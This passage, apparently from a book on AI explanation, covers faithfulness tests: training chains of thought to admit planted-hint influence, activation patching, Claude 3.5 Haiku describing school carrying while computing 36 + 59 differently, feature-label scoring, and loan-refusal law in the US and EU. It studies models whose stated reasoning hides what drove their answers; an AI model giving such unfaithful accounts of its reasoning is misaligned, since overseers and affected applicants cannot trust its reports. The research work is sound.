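If a simulator can score explanations, developers can also train models to write explanations that score well. Hase and Potts call their method Counterfactual Simulation Training. In its main form, it returns to planted hints:

1. The model answers a question with a hint and writes a chain of thought. It also answers the question without the hint.
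2. A simulator reads the chain of thought and predicts the answer without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its chain of thought to state openly that the hint influenced it. It can try up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly.
4. The researchers train the model to write more like the successful texts and less like the failures, and then repeat the process.

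The rewriting made training about five times as efficient as waiting for the model to produce good examples by itself.

A model could catch every influence by always blaming the hint, so the score also penalises false confessions:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

If a monitor reading the chain of thought detects 80% of the influenced answers and correctly identifies 90% of the others as uninfluenced, the score is √(0.80 × 0.90), or about 0.85. Training raised this score by about 35 percentage points, more than describing the test to the model or having it reason for longer did. Larger models were no more faithful to begin with, but they improved more.

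The training aims only to make the model's chain of thought mention the hints it follows, not to stop the model from following them. The model may follow the hint about the Stanford professor as often as before. For a lender, this training would make a bias easier to find but would not remove it.

Hase and Potts also trained models on more general questions, such as the original question with "most" changed to "least". They kept only questions on which the simulator's own answer differed from the explained model's, so that the simulator couldn't predict the model's answer just by solving the question itself. The improvement on these questions was only about two points. The large gain therefore seems specific to reporting a known kind of influence, which a model can do in a single sentence. Describing how it will answer a range of related questions is much harder.

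When models were trained on hints in favour of an answer, the gain in faithfulness did not extend to hints against one. The models may have learned to report the kind of influence that the training rewarded, without getting better at describing their reasoning in general. For the same reason, a developer who trains a model on NSG, as Mayne and colleagues suggest, would need a different test to check whether its explanations had become more faithful.

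## Does looking inside the model settle whether an explanation is right?

Tests that use only a model's answers can't distinguish two models that give the same answers for different reasons. The two lending programs described earlier, one using debt and the other using postcodes, differ only in the steps between the application and the decision. Anyone with access to a network can record and alter those steps, which seems the most direct way to check an explanation. This test is demanding when the explanation makes a precise claim about one place in the network. But explanations that contradict each other can pass the same internal test.

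### Copying a value from one run into another

Suppose a network adds three numbers. According to the explanation, it first adds the first two, stores their sum at a particular internal site, and then adds the third. Researchers can check this with activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of a network into another:

1. Run the network on 1, 2, 3. The output is 6.
2. Run it on a second input that begins 4, 5, and record the value at the site.
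3. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace the value at the site with the recorded one and let the network finish.

If the explanation is right, the site now holds 9 instead of 3, and the network will add the original third number, 3, and output 12. Any other output counts against the explanation and may show what is wrong with it. If the output is still 6, the network probably gets the sum from somewhere else. If it is 9, the site may hold only one of the first two numbers, but we can't tell which, because 4 + 2 + 3 and 1 + 5 + 3 both equal 9.

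The test applies Woodward's idea of a cause, something that would change the outcome if we changed it, to the middle of a calculation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call the swap an interchange intervention. A single success could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and calculate a score:

interchange accuracy = swaps that give the predicted output ÷ all swaps

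A lender could test a claim about debt in the same way. If one site in the model holds the applicant's debt ratio, copying its value from a low-debt application into the refused one should produce an approval. If copying the signal for religion also changes the decision, a refusal letter that mentions only debt is incomplete.

Patching avoids part of the problem with damaged inputs, because the inserted value is one the network produced while reading a second, real input. But researchers can still choose that second input badly. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) compared two ways of creating it for a task where a model had to pick the illogical statement from a pair. When random noise was added to the words, the model gave both answers about the same probability, as if it could no longer do the task, but it changed its answer correctly when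 words were swapped to reverse the right answer.

Even with natural inputs, patching may combine signals that the network never encounters together, such as the debt signal from one application and the monthly payments from another. *Position* (2026), a paper about unstated assumptions in this field, lists three that patching relies on. The patched parts must account for every route to the output, the patch must not activate a normally dormant route, and the measured output must reflect what researchers want to know. For instance, if the network in our example kept a second copy of the sum elsewhere, it might output 6 after the swap even though it normally uses the site.

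Yeo and colleagues also used patching to score explanations that a model writes after answering. They measured how much each internal value, at each word and layer, affected the answer and how much it affected the explanation. The score is the similarity between the two sets of effects, with 100 for a perfect match. On commonsense questions, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 scored 18 before its developers trained it to follow instructions and 39 afterwards.

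This score measures whether the answer and the explanation draw on the same parts of the network, but not whether the explanation is true. A letter that wrongly said a low debt ratio counted against the applicant could still score well if it drew on the same debt signal as the refusal. Patching can test an explanation's claim only after someone has translated it into a prediction about a particular site in the network.

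### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used internal evidence to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where they work. They replaced part of the network with a more readable substitute built from features, which are internal signals that researchers can treat as units, such as one that responds to Texas or to numbers ending in 6. For a particular prompt, they traced which features influenced which others and drew the result as a diagram. They then tested the diagram by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

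In one of their simpler examples, Claude completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the diagram, Dallas activates features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", according to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, DeepLearning.AI's report on the study. This is the same kind of test as our swap of 9 for 3.

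Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One roughly estimated the total, while the other worked out the last digit exactly from the 6 and the 9. Combined, they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests in its summary of the research that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to learn for itself how to do the arithmetic.

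This is better evidence against a self-explanation than most tests of behaviour can provide. The school method and the two routes give the same answer, so correct sums can't show which one the model used.

Claude's account is partly right, since the method it described and the one in the diagram both handle the 6 and the 9 separately. They differ on the carried 1 and the tens. The diagram is good evidence that the two routes exist, but weaker evidence that no carrying happens anywhere else, because the substitute network reproduces only part of the original's calculation. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude may also have taken the question as a request to show how such a sum is done. We can conclude that its answer omitted an important part of how it got 95, but not that it never carries.

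### Scoring the descriptions of internal features

The diagram of how Claude does addition depends on the labels researchers give its features. If the feature they call "numbers ending in 6" responds to something else, they have misread the diagram. A large model can have millions of features, too many for people to label, so researchers have language models write and score the labels.

In 2023, Steven Bills and others at OpenAI introduced the approach that most later work follows:

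1. A language model reads passages in which the feature was strongly active and writes a description, such as "words about debt".
2. A simulator receives the description and new passages, and predicts where the feature will be active.
3. The researchers compare the predictions with the feature's real activity.

Bills and others used the correlation between predicted and real activity as the score. In some newer versions, the simulator only predicts whether the feature is active in a passage, and the score is how often it is right. Both are simulatability tests, except that the simulator predicts an internal signal instead of a decision.

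The choice of test passages can make a poor description look good. Suppose the simulator correctly flags 80% of the passages in which a feature is active and wrongly flags 20% of the others. In a test with 50 passages of each kind, it is right 80% of the time. But if the feature is active in only one passage in a thousand, then among 100,000 ordinary passages the simulator will correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 19,980. Someone using the description to search for the feature would nearly always find passages in which it is inactive.

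A feature can also score highly without reflecting anything the model has learned. In the randomisation experiments described earlier, features from random networks and partly random autoencoders scored almost as well as features from trained ones. The descriptions may still have been accurate, because even a random network can contain a signal that responds to particular words.

The score also covers only a feature's input side. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this side, which determines when the feature is active, from the output side, which is the feature's effect on what the model does. If a feature were active exactly when a text mentioned debt, a description saying so would get a perfect score even if the feature had no effect on the rest of the network. In 2025, Yoav Gur-Arieh and others found that descriptions based on the texts that activate a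 feature often failed to capture its effect on the output. Descriptions based on the words the feature made more likely captured this effect better, and combining the two worked best.

To test the output side, researchers have to change the feature and observe what the model does, which brings us back to patching.

### When several explanations pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests of this kind single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be broken down in different ways, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse". A mechanistic explanation has to include the steps the network uses and the neurons that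 carry them out.

The network was small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR without the rest, and found 85 that never made a mistake. On average, the neurons' activity in each circuit fitted 536 different ways of assigning logical steps to them. The researchers then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

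The median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. No network had exactly one explanation. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network may contain duplicates of an algorithm, and then both explanations would be partly right. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the small random noise added here, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Networks trained to do several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, though the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four operations.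 The researchers accept that large language models may differ from these tiny networks, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show it. In the XOR network, at least, passing the test perfectly did not show which algorithm the network used.

### A translation that does too much

Larger networks are also harder to check because they seldom keep a value in one neuron or a few. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) discusses a network that is given two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Researchers can read the method from weights they set by hand, but not from the weights of a trained network. Geiger and colleagues report that no group of neurons in one trained network stood for "the first pair is the same". When researchers rotated the coordinates of a layer, so that each new number was a mixture of many neurons,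 one of the new numbers passed the swap test.

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. It adjusts the mapping between neurons and the explanation's variables until swaps produce the outputs the explanation predicts as often as possible. Because the mapping is trained to make the explanation fit, a flexible enough mapping can carry out the explanation's algorithm itself, even if the model doesn't use that algorithm.

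In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak conditions, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs the task if the translation can take any form. They also showed this in practice, using the task of completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible translation, interchange accuracy reached 100% on untrained language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

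Researchers could address this problem by allowing only simple translations. In the same experiment, linear translations, which only rotate the coordinates, came close to perfect accuracy only after the model was trained. But with this restriction, researchers would miss anything that a network stores in a more complicated form, and they have no agreed way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

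*Parasite Features* shows that fairly simple translations can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues invented a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which a sentence about a man takes a singular verb and a sentence about a woman takes a plural one ("The woman next to the counter are"). They looked for this rule in Pythia-1b, a small open language model, using a rotation and one extra adjustment to two of the rotated coordinates. Copying the supposed feature from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made a plural verb much more likely, as if the model followed the rule.

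The network has one direction in its activations (a particular mixture of neurons) that separates men from women, and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The two directions are unrelated in normal use, but the translation joins them, so swapping the first changes the second. The researchers call the result a parasite feature.

They then found what appears to be a parasite feature behind a much more plausible explanation, that the model carries the 1, as in school addition. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open model, on sums of two-digit numbers. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If a site stores whether there is a carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a site, but translation, which is slightly more flexible, found one that changed the answers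 as predicted.

The researchers therefore deleted the supposed carry feature and gave the model ordinary sums:

| What the researchers deleted | Correct sums |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The supposed carry feature | 98.8% |
| Random directions (average of ten trials) | 99.1% |

With the feature deleted, the model could still add almost as well, so it apparently didn't need the feature. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't conclusive, because networks can compensate for missing parts. They also showed that a similar translation could use the carry signal to change the sum by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do.

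This result is relevant to Claude's explanation of 36 + 59, although it does not show how Claude adds, because Llama is a different model. If someone had tested "I carried the 1" on Llama with swaps alone, the explanation would have passed, and evidence from inside the model would have supported an account that was probably false.

### Does it matter if there is more than one?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the proof that an unrestricted translation can find any algorithm in any network that does the task. They grant that, in a minimal sense, the network implements all of these algorithms, because each gives researchers a way to control the network's output. But they deny that all of them are good explanations. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new kinds of input, since we seldom want to explain only the behaviour we have already observed.

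They give the example of a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures match in the same way. If she has learned the general method, she should also succeed when one of the pairs consists of arrows. For language models, they cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others, which found that locating a model's internal variables helped predict how it would do on variants of a task. For example, if the task is to judge whether a price lies between two others, a variant might change the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

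This reply has some experimental support. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained their translation on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low. A translation that works only for the names it was trained on does not identify a general method in the network.

Testing on new inputs of the same kind is not enough, because the parasite features also passed on examples held out of training. To expose them, a tester would need to try a more unusual variation or look at how the network behaves without the swap. Geiger and colleagues also abandon the idea that there must be one right explanation, since two could predict equally well.

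An earlier dispute concerned the same issue. Aleksandar Makelov and others warned in 2024 that patching can create an illusion by activating a route that is normally dormant. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that using such a route does not in itself make an explanation unfaithful, and that the explanations still met the practical goals of prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues think researchers can resolve the dispute by stating what they want an explanation for. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues argue that an explanation is unfaithful if it joins two directions that the model uses independently, even if it gives researchers perfect control.

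Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think there is one ideal explanation of a network's behaviour, in terms of the internal structure it gains from training. But even if such an explanation exists, researchers need a test to identify it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's layer-by-layer comparison has to allow some simplification, such as treating a range of values as "on", and hundreds of explanations of a single XOR circuit passed a check of this kind. Requiring a closer match would rule out some of them but make the explanations harder to follow.

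Even without finding a unique explanation, researchers can rule out more bad ones. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a route sufficient to produce a behaviour may not be necessary for it. A swap shows sufficiency, so a tester should also delete the site and check whether the behaviour suffers, as with the carried 1. Deleting the site has the same weakness as deleting words, since a back-up can hide the loss, but an explanation that passes both tests is more credible than one that passes just the swap or just the deletion.

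The two papers led by Sutter also suggest a simple control. Before trusting a successful search, researchers can run the same search on a network with random weights, or for an absurd rule, such as the one about women and plural verbs. If the control search also succeeds, the original success is only weak evidence that the explanation is right. Poché and colleagues used a deliberately empty explanation for the same purpose with simulators.

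How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the question. The 85 XOR circuits all give the same outputs, so in each one the answer depends on both inputs, and they differ only in how they compute it. An applicant who wants to know whether a sentence about religion changed the decision doesn't need to choose between rival diagrams of the network, because running the application again with a different sentence tests that more directly. An engineer who wants to remove religion's influence on the network does have to choose, because editing a site the network doesn't use would leave the bias in place.

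## Which test suits which purpose, and what does the law ask for?

Measures of faithfulness can disagree, so anyone who uses one has to be able to defend the choice. For loan refusals, the law partly determines that choice.

### Three choices in every measure

Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness measure down into three choices:

- which comparisons to run, meaning which altered inputs to set beside the real one
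- what counts as a favourable response from the model
- how to combine the results into one score

They write this as:

faithfulness of explanation *e* = A over comparisons ω from ν of [ ℓ(ω) ]

Here ν is the set of comparisons and how often each occurs, ℓ grades the model's response to each comparison, and A combines the grades.

Infidelity, for example, uses random changes to the input as its comparisons. A response is favourable if the output changes by about as much as the attribution predicts. The penalty is the squared gap between the predicted and actual change, averaged over all the comparisons.

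Faithfulness correlation, like infidelity, compares predicted and observed changes, but it measures how well they correlate. Suppose that removing debt, income and job history from an application lowers the model's score by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and an attribution gives them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The correlation is perfect because the proportions are right, but infidelity penalises the attribution because every number is twice as large as the observed change. The doubling wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to know which factor had the largest effect, but it would mislead an applicant trying to work out how much debt to pay off.

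The second choice can matter just as much. An explanation does well on comprehensiveness if the score falls when the tester removes the stated reasons, whereas it can do well on PGI if the score moves in either direction. If an applicant's savings counted in their favour, a letter that gave savings as a reason for the refusal could do well on PGI, so PGI would be the wrong measure for a refusal letter.

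### Are some measures simply wrong?

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why measures of faithfulness might give different results. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might share one idea but fill in its details differently, or they might be measuring exactly the same thing with different errors.

They argue that the second reason best explains the eight measures they examined. All eight check an explanation against the model's outputs, but they are based on different interpretations of what the explanation means. Like a rationale, a list of numbers can be interpreted in more than one way. It might be a set of predictions, a ranking, or a way of picking out the top few factors.

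Other researchers blame the measures. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miquel Miró-Nicolau and others, which concluded that some of these measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

Some measures give wrong answers even when everyone agrees on the claim. If a score changes only because deleting the debt ratio leaves the form incomplete, the change is not evidence that the refusal depended on debt, whatever the purpose. Shanklin and colleagues allow for such errors. They accept that the choice of replacement for a removed feature may depend on purpose in one setting and cause errors in another.

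Their framework also makes faithfulness tests look more alike than they are, because it admits only tests that compare outputs for real and altered inputs. That excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and tests that examine a network's internals. Someone who thinks an explanation must match the model's internal steps has a rival idea of faithfulness. The two ideas set different requirements for explaining the two lending programs that make the same decisions by different routes.

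A measure can fit the framework without being sensible. Comprehensiveness with its sign reversed would also fit, but it would give higher scores to explanations that name irrelevant words. The framework shows a tester's choices, but the tester has to justify them based on the setting.

### The letter after a refused loan

In the US, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons or say that they can ask for them. Congress added this requirement to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, expecting that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain themselves. The reasons should also show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their application or correct an error.

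The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, sets out the details in its official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored.
- For a credit scoring system, the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender must give the actual reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, as with the age of a car.
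- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

These rules are mostly about faithfulness. If a sentence about religion was a principal reason for a refusal, a letter that mentioned only debt would break them, even if it seemed plausible.

The CFPB doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, but gives two examples. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, as on a traditional scorecard. A neural network doesn't produce such scores, so the lender needs a way to calculate them.

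Vijayan Nair and others at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, proposed a procedure in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise. Several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history".
2. Choose a reference, which is the profile of an applicant the model would approve.
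3. Use B-Shap, a version of SHAP, to divide the difference between the applicant's risk score and the reference's among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest contributions in the letter.

Shanklin and colleagues worked out which faithfulness measure this procedure implies. The tester replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values, and calculates:

score of a letter = correlation between the fall in risk and the share of the letter's reasons that were replaced

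A letter scores well if the risk falls most when the tester replaces the factors the letter names. The measure gives extra weight to very small and very large groups of factors. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, among letters of the same length, those with the highest score are exactly the ones the procedure selects. The bank couldn't use this measure as an independent check, since its own letters would always get the highest score. But the measure makes the procedure's assumptions easier to see.

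### What the purpose of the letter settles

The choice of reference can change the reasons in the letter. In an invented example, each percentage point of debt ratio adds 0.1 to the risk score, and each missing year of credit history adds 0.2. The applicant has a debt ratio of 48% and three years of history.

Compared with a narrowly approved borrower, with a debt ratio of 43% and four years of history, the applicant's debt adds 0.5 to their score and their short history adds 0.2, so the main reason is debt. Compared with a very strong borrower, with a debt ratio of 38% and twelve years of history, debt adds 1.0 and history adds 1.8, so the main reason is history. A letter giving history as the main reason might persuade the applicant to wait for years, although lowering their debt ratio to 41% would give them the same score as the narrowly approved borrower.

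Shanklin and colleagues make a good case for a reference close to the approval line. The letter explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and applicants need to know where they fell short. The first of the CFPB's two methods also uses people who only just passed as the reference. The second uses the average of all applicants, so the rules permit a reference near the line but don't require one. The bank's procedure allows such a reference too, but the example in its paper uses a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

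It is harder to decide how to treat factors that matter only in combination. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card balances together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone.

| Factor | Contribution according to B-Shap | Fall in risk if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit checks | 2.5 | 2.5 |
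| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card balances | 2 | 4 |

B-Shap splits the joint effect equally, so a letter with two reasons would list late payments and recent credit checks. But correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the card balances in the file were wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check them.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't solve the problem, because it can again miss factors that back each other up. Suppose the model adds a penalty if *either* of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter.

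Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law's purposes count against B-Shap's ranking in some cases but don't determine what should replace it. A letter with four reasons would avoid the problem in their example, but a real model may use many more factors. They leave the procedure's other choices, how to grade the responses and how to combine the results, for future work.

### Where the US rules stand now

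The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The CFPB withdrew this circular and a later one about sample forms for such letters on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

Lenders no longer have an explicit warning, but they must still give accurate reasons. That duty comes from the Act and its regulation, and the official interpretation contains no exception for complex models.

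The CFPB then changed the rules on discrimination. The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). It removes the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful for putting a protected group at a disadvantage, even without intent to discriminate. Two non-profit organisations and two companies have challenged the rule in court, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule keeps the duty to give reasons.

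If the new rule survives, it will matter more whether a model used religion itself or a postcode that closely correlates with it. Under the rule, a neutral factor counts as discrimination only if somebody designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or disadvantage people. An auditor would need a perturbation test to find out which factor the model used, since AXE can't distinguish religion from the postcode.

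States can add their own requirements. From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A complete list of the data would help an applicant find an error, but it wouldn't show which items led to the refusal.

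### The right to an explanation in the EU

The leading European case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit and told her it had weighted certain facts about her equally. An Austrian court found that this did not explain how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at the score.

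The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought this information should include CK's data, the formula, and the value she received for each factor. So that she could check that it was true, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

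In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation also had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. This rules out a complete record of the network's calculation, which satisfied Hempel and Oppenheim's four conditions too easily. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual.

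The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the assessment that led to the refusal differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described, the firm had to explain the difference.

It is less clear how CK could find out whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must allow her to check this, and the judges did not grant such a right in their answer. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court might then be able to test the explanation, but the ruling only requires it to weigh the competing interests.

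Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision that affects them and of the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it should matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with an AI system's help.

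Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain products. Article 86 isn't one of those duties, so it's unclear whether the delay covers it. But it applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, so applicants probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

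### Which requirements can be checked without people?

A lender or regulator can check some of these requirements by running the model. They can test whether the stated reasons are among the factors it used, and whether the result would have changed if the applicant's data had been different. The answers don't depend on who reads the explanation, although back-ups and unnatural inputs can make them hard to find.

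It is harder to show that a letter includes every principal reason. The tester has to vary factors that the letter doesn't mention, and may not think of the right one. This is easier with a scorecard of twenty factors than with a language model that reads the whole application, because any sentence in the application could have affected the decision.

The EU also requires that an explanation let people understand which of their data the company used, so that they can contest the decision. Whether it does so depends on the recipient. Researchers could test this by showing the letter to refused applicants and asking them which data the lender used and what they would challenge. A simulator might catch a badly confusing letter, but its answers are a poor guide to what people will understand. A judge or an official will often decide whether an explanation is clear enough just by reading it, which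 is weaker evidence than a user study.

The US rules require less understanding on the applicant's part. A letter that gives "length of residence" as a reason can be accurate and complete without telling applicants whether they had moved too recently. It would pass every check on the model without teaching the applicant anything, even though teaching applicants was one of the reasons for requiring the letter.

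### Matching the test to the purpose

Outside lending, regulation may not narrow the choice of test. The tester still has to decide what the explanation claims and what somebody will do with it. An engineer looking for a fault can work with a copy of the model, whereas a letter to an applicant has to be true of the model that made the decision. An auditor may find a pattern over thousands of cases more useful than an explanation of one. Someone overseeing a language model needs to know how it will behave in new cases.

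| Purpose | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Plant the suspected fault in a copy of the model and check whether the explanations reveal it. To locate the fault, swap and delete internal signals. | The copy may work differently from the original, and a swap can succeed at a site the model doesn't normally use. |
| Audit | Run many pairs of natural inputs that differ in one detail, and count the decisions that change. | It finds only the influences that the auditor thinks of testing. |
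| Notice to a person | Replace the stated reasons with values typical of people who were narrowly approved, separately and together. Then vary the factors the notice leaves out. | Back-ups and combined effects can hide a reason, and the result doesn't show whether the person understands the notice. |
| Oversight of a language model | Check whether its explanations help to predict its answers in new cases, and report separately the cases in which its answer changes. | A model could explain itself well in ordinary cases and mislead in the few that matter. |

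## Does machine reasoning resemble human thought?

A language model's reasons for refusing a loan read much like a loan officer's. Someone who reads "the debt is too high for this income" will probably assume that the model weighed one against the other, as an officer would. That assumption combines several claims about how machines resemble people:

- They give the same answers and make the same mistakes.
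- They go through similar steps.
- They have the same kinds of mental states, such as beliefs and doubts.

A machine that gives the same answers as a person may not reach them the same way, just as a calculator and an accountant get the same totals by different methods. Even if the machine did go through the same steps as a person, that wouldn't establish that it believes anything.

### The same answers and the same mistakes

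Correct answers are weak evidence that a model reasons like a person, because any two systems that do a task well will mostly agree. Shared mistakes are better evidence, and language models share many of the errors that psychologists have found in people. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports that models give too much weight to whatever they read first, change their answers when a question is reworded, and favour information that fits what came before.

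People and models both reason more accurately when an argument's content is believable, according to EurekAlert!'s *Reasoning test examples*, which summarises experiments by Andrew Lampinen and others. For example, "All mammals can fly, whales are mammals, so whales can fly" is a valid argument, but its absurd conclusion makes its validity harder to see.

People and language models can make the same mistake for different reasons. Song and colleagues trace the models' biases partly to the human writing they learn from and to training that rewards the answers human raters prefer, but also to the design of the network. Most language models process each word using only the words before it, which can make the order of information matter by itself. In people, order effects presumably come from the limits of memory and attention instead.

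A resemblance can also disappear when developers improve a model. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, a 2023 study of OpenAI's GPT models, reported that human-like intuitive errors appeared in earlier models and disappeared in ChatGPT.

In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested how people and models understand the word "if". Most people take "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" to mean that you won't get the money unless you mow. They often take "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" to mean that the pizza is there either way. Neither conclusion follows from logic, where "if p, then q" rules out only the case in which p is true and q is false.

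The researchers gave short scenes to 313 native speakers of Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish, and to 25 language models. In the most important scenes, a condition was false. In one, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, but the lawn had not been mowed, and the question was whether he got the money. In another, the condition was that John was hungry, but he wasn't, and the question was whether there was pizza in the oven. The target answer was "no" to questions like the one about the lawn and "yes" to questions like the one about the pizza.

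People gave the target answer more than 88% of the time for the lawn type and 57% of the time for the pizza type. Most models applied a single rule to both. Twelve of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the logic closely and usually drew neither conclusion. Another eight treated every "if" as "only if", which gives the target answer about the lawn but not about the pizza. Llama 3.3, for instance, gave the target answer 97% of the time for the lawn type and 17% for the pizza type. Models built for reasoning did no better than the others.

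Morosi and colleagues conclude that most models apply rules accurately but do not reason like people. The result is convincing for these sentences, at least for models available in autumn 2025. But people gave the target answer to the pizza questions only 57% of the time, and that average doesn't show that individuals switched flexibly between the two readings. Some may have used a single rule throughout, like the models. It is also reasonable to answer that Mary's promise doesn't settle whether Paul got the money. The models that gave such answers differed from most people by being more strictly logical.

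A model trained to imitate people should match them more closely. In 2025, Marcel Binz and others introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained further on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than psychologists' specialised models did. It still predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task.

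Critics replied that predicting people's choices doesn't show how people make them. Jeffrey Bowers and others reported that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give the same response, and found that Centaur still tended to predict what the original participants had chosen. This is partly because Centaur sees each participant's earlier choices, which contain patterns that help predict later ones regardless of the instructions. Centaur may therefore be a useful stand-in for people in experiments like those it learned from, but its predictions are poor evidence that it works as a mind does.

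### Do hard problems take both of them longer?

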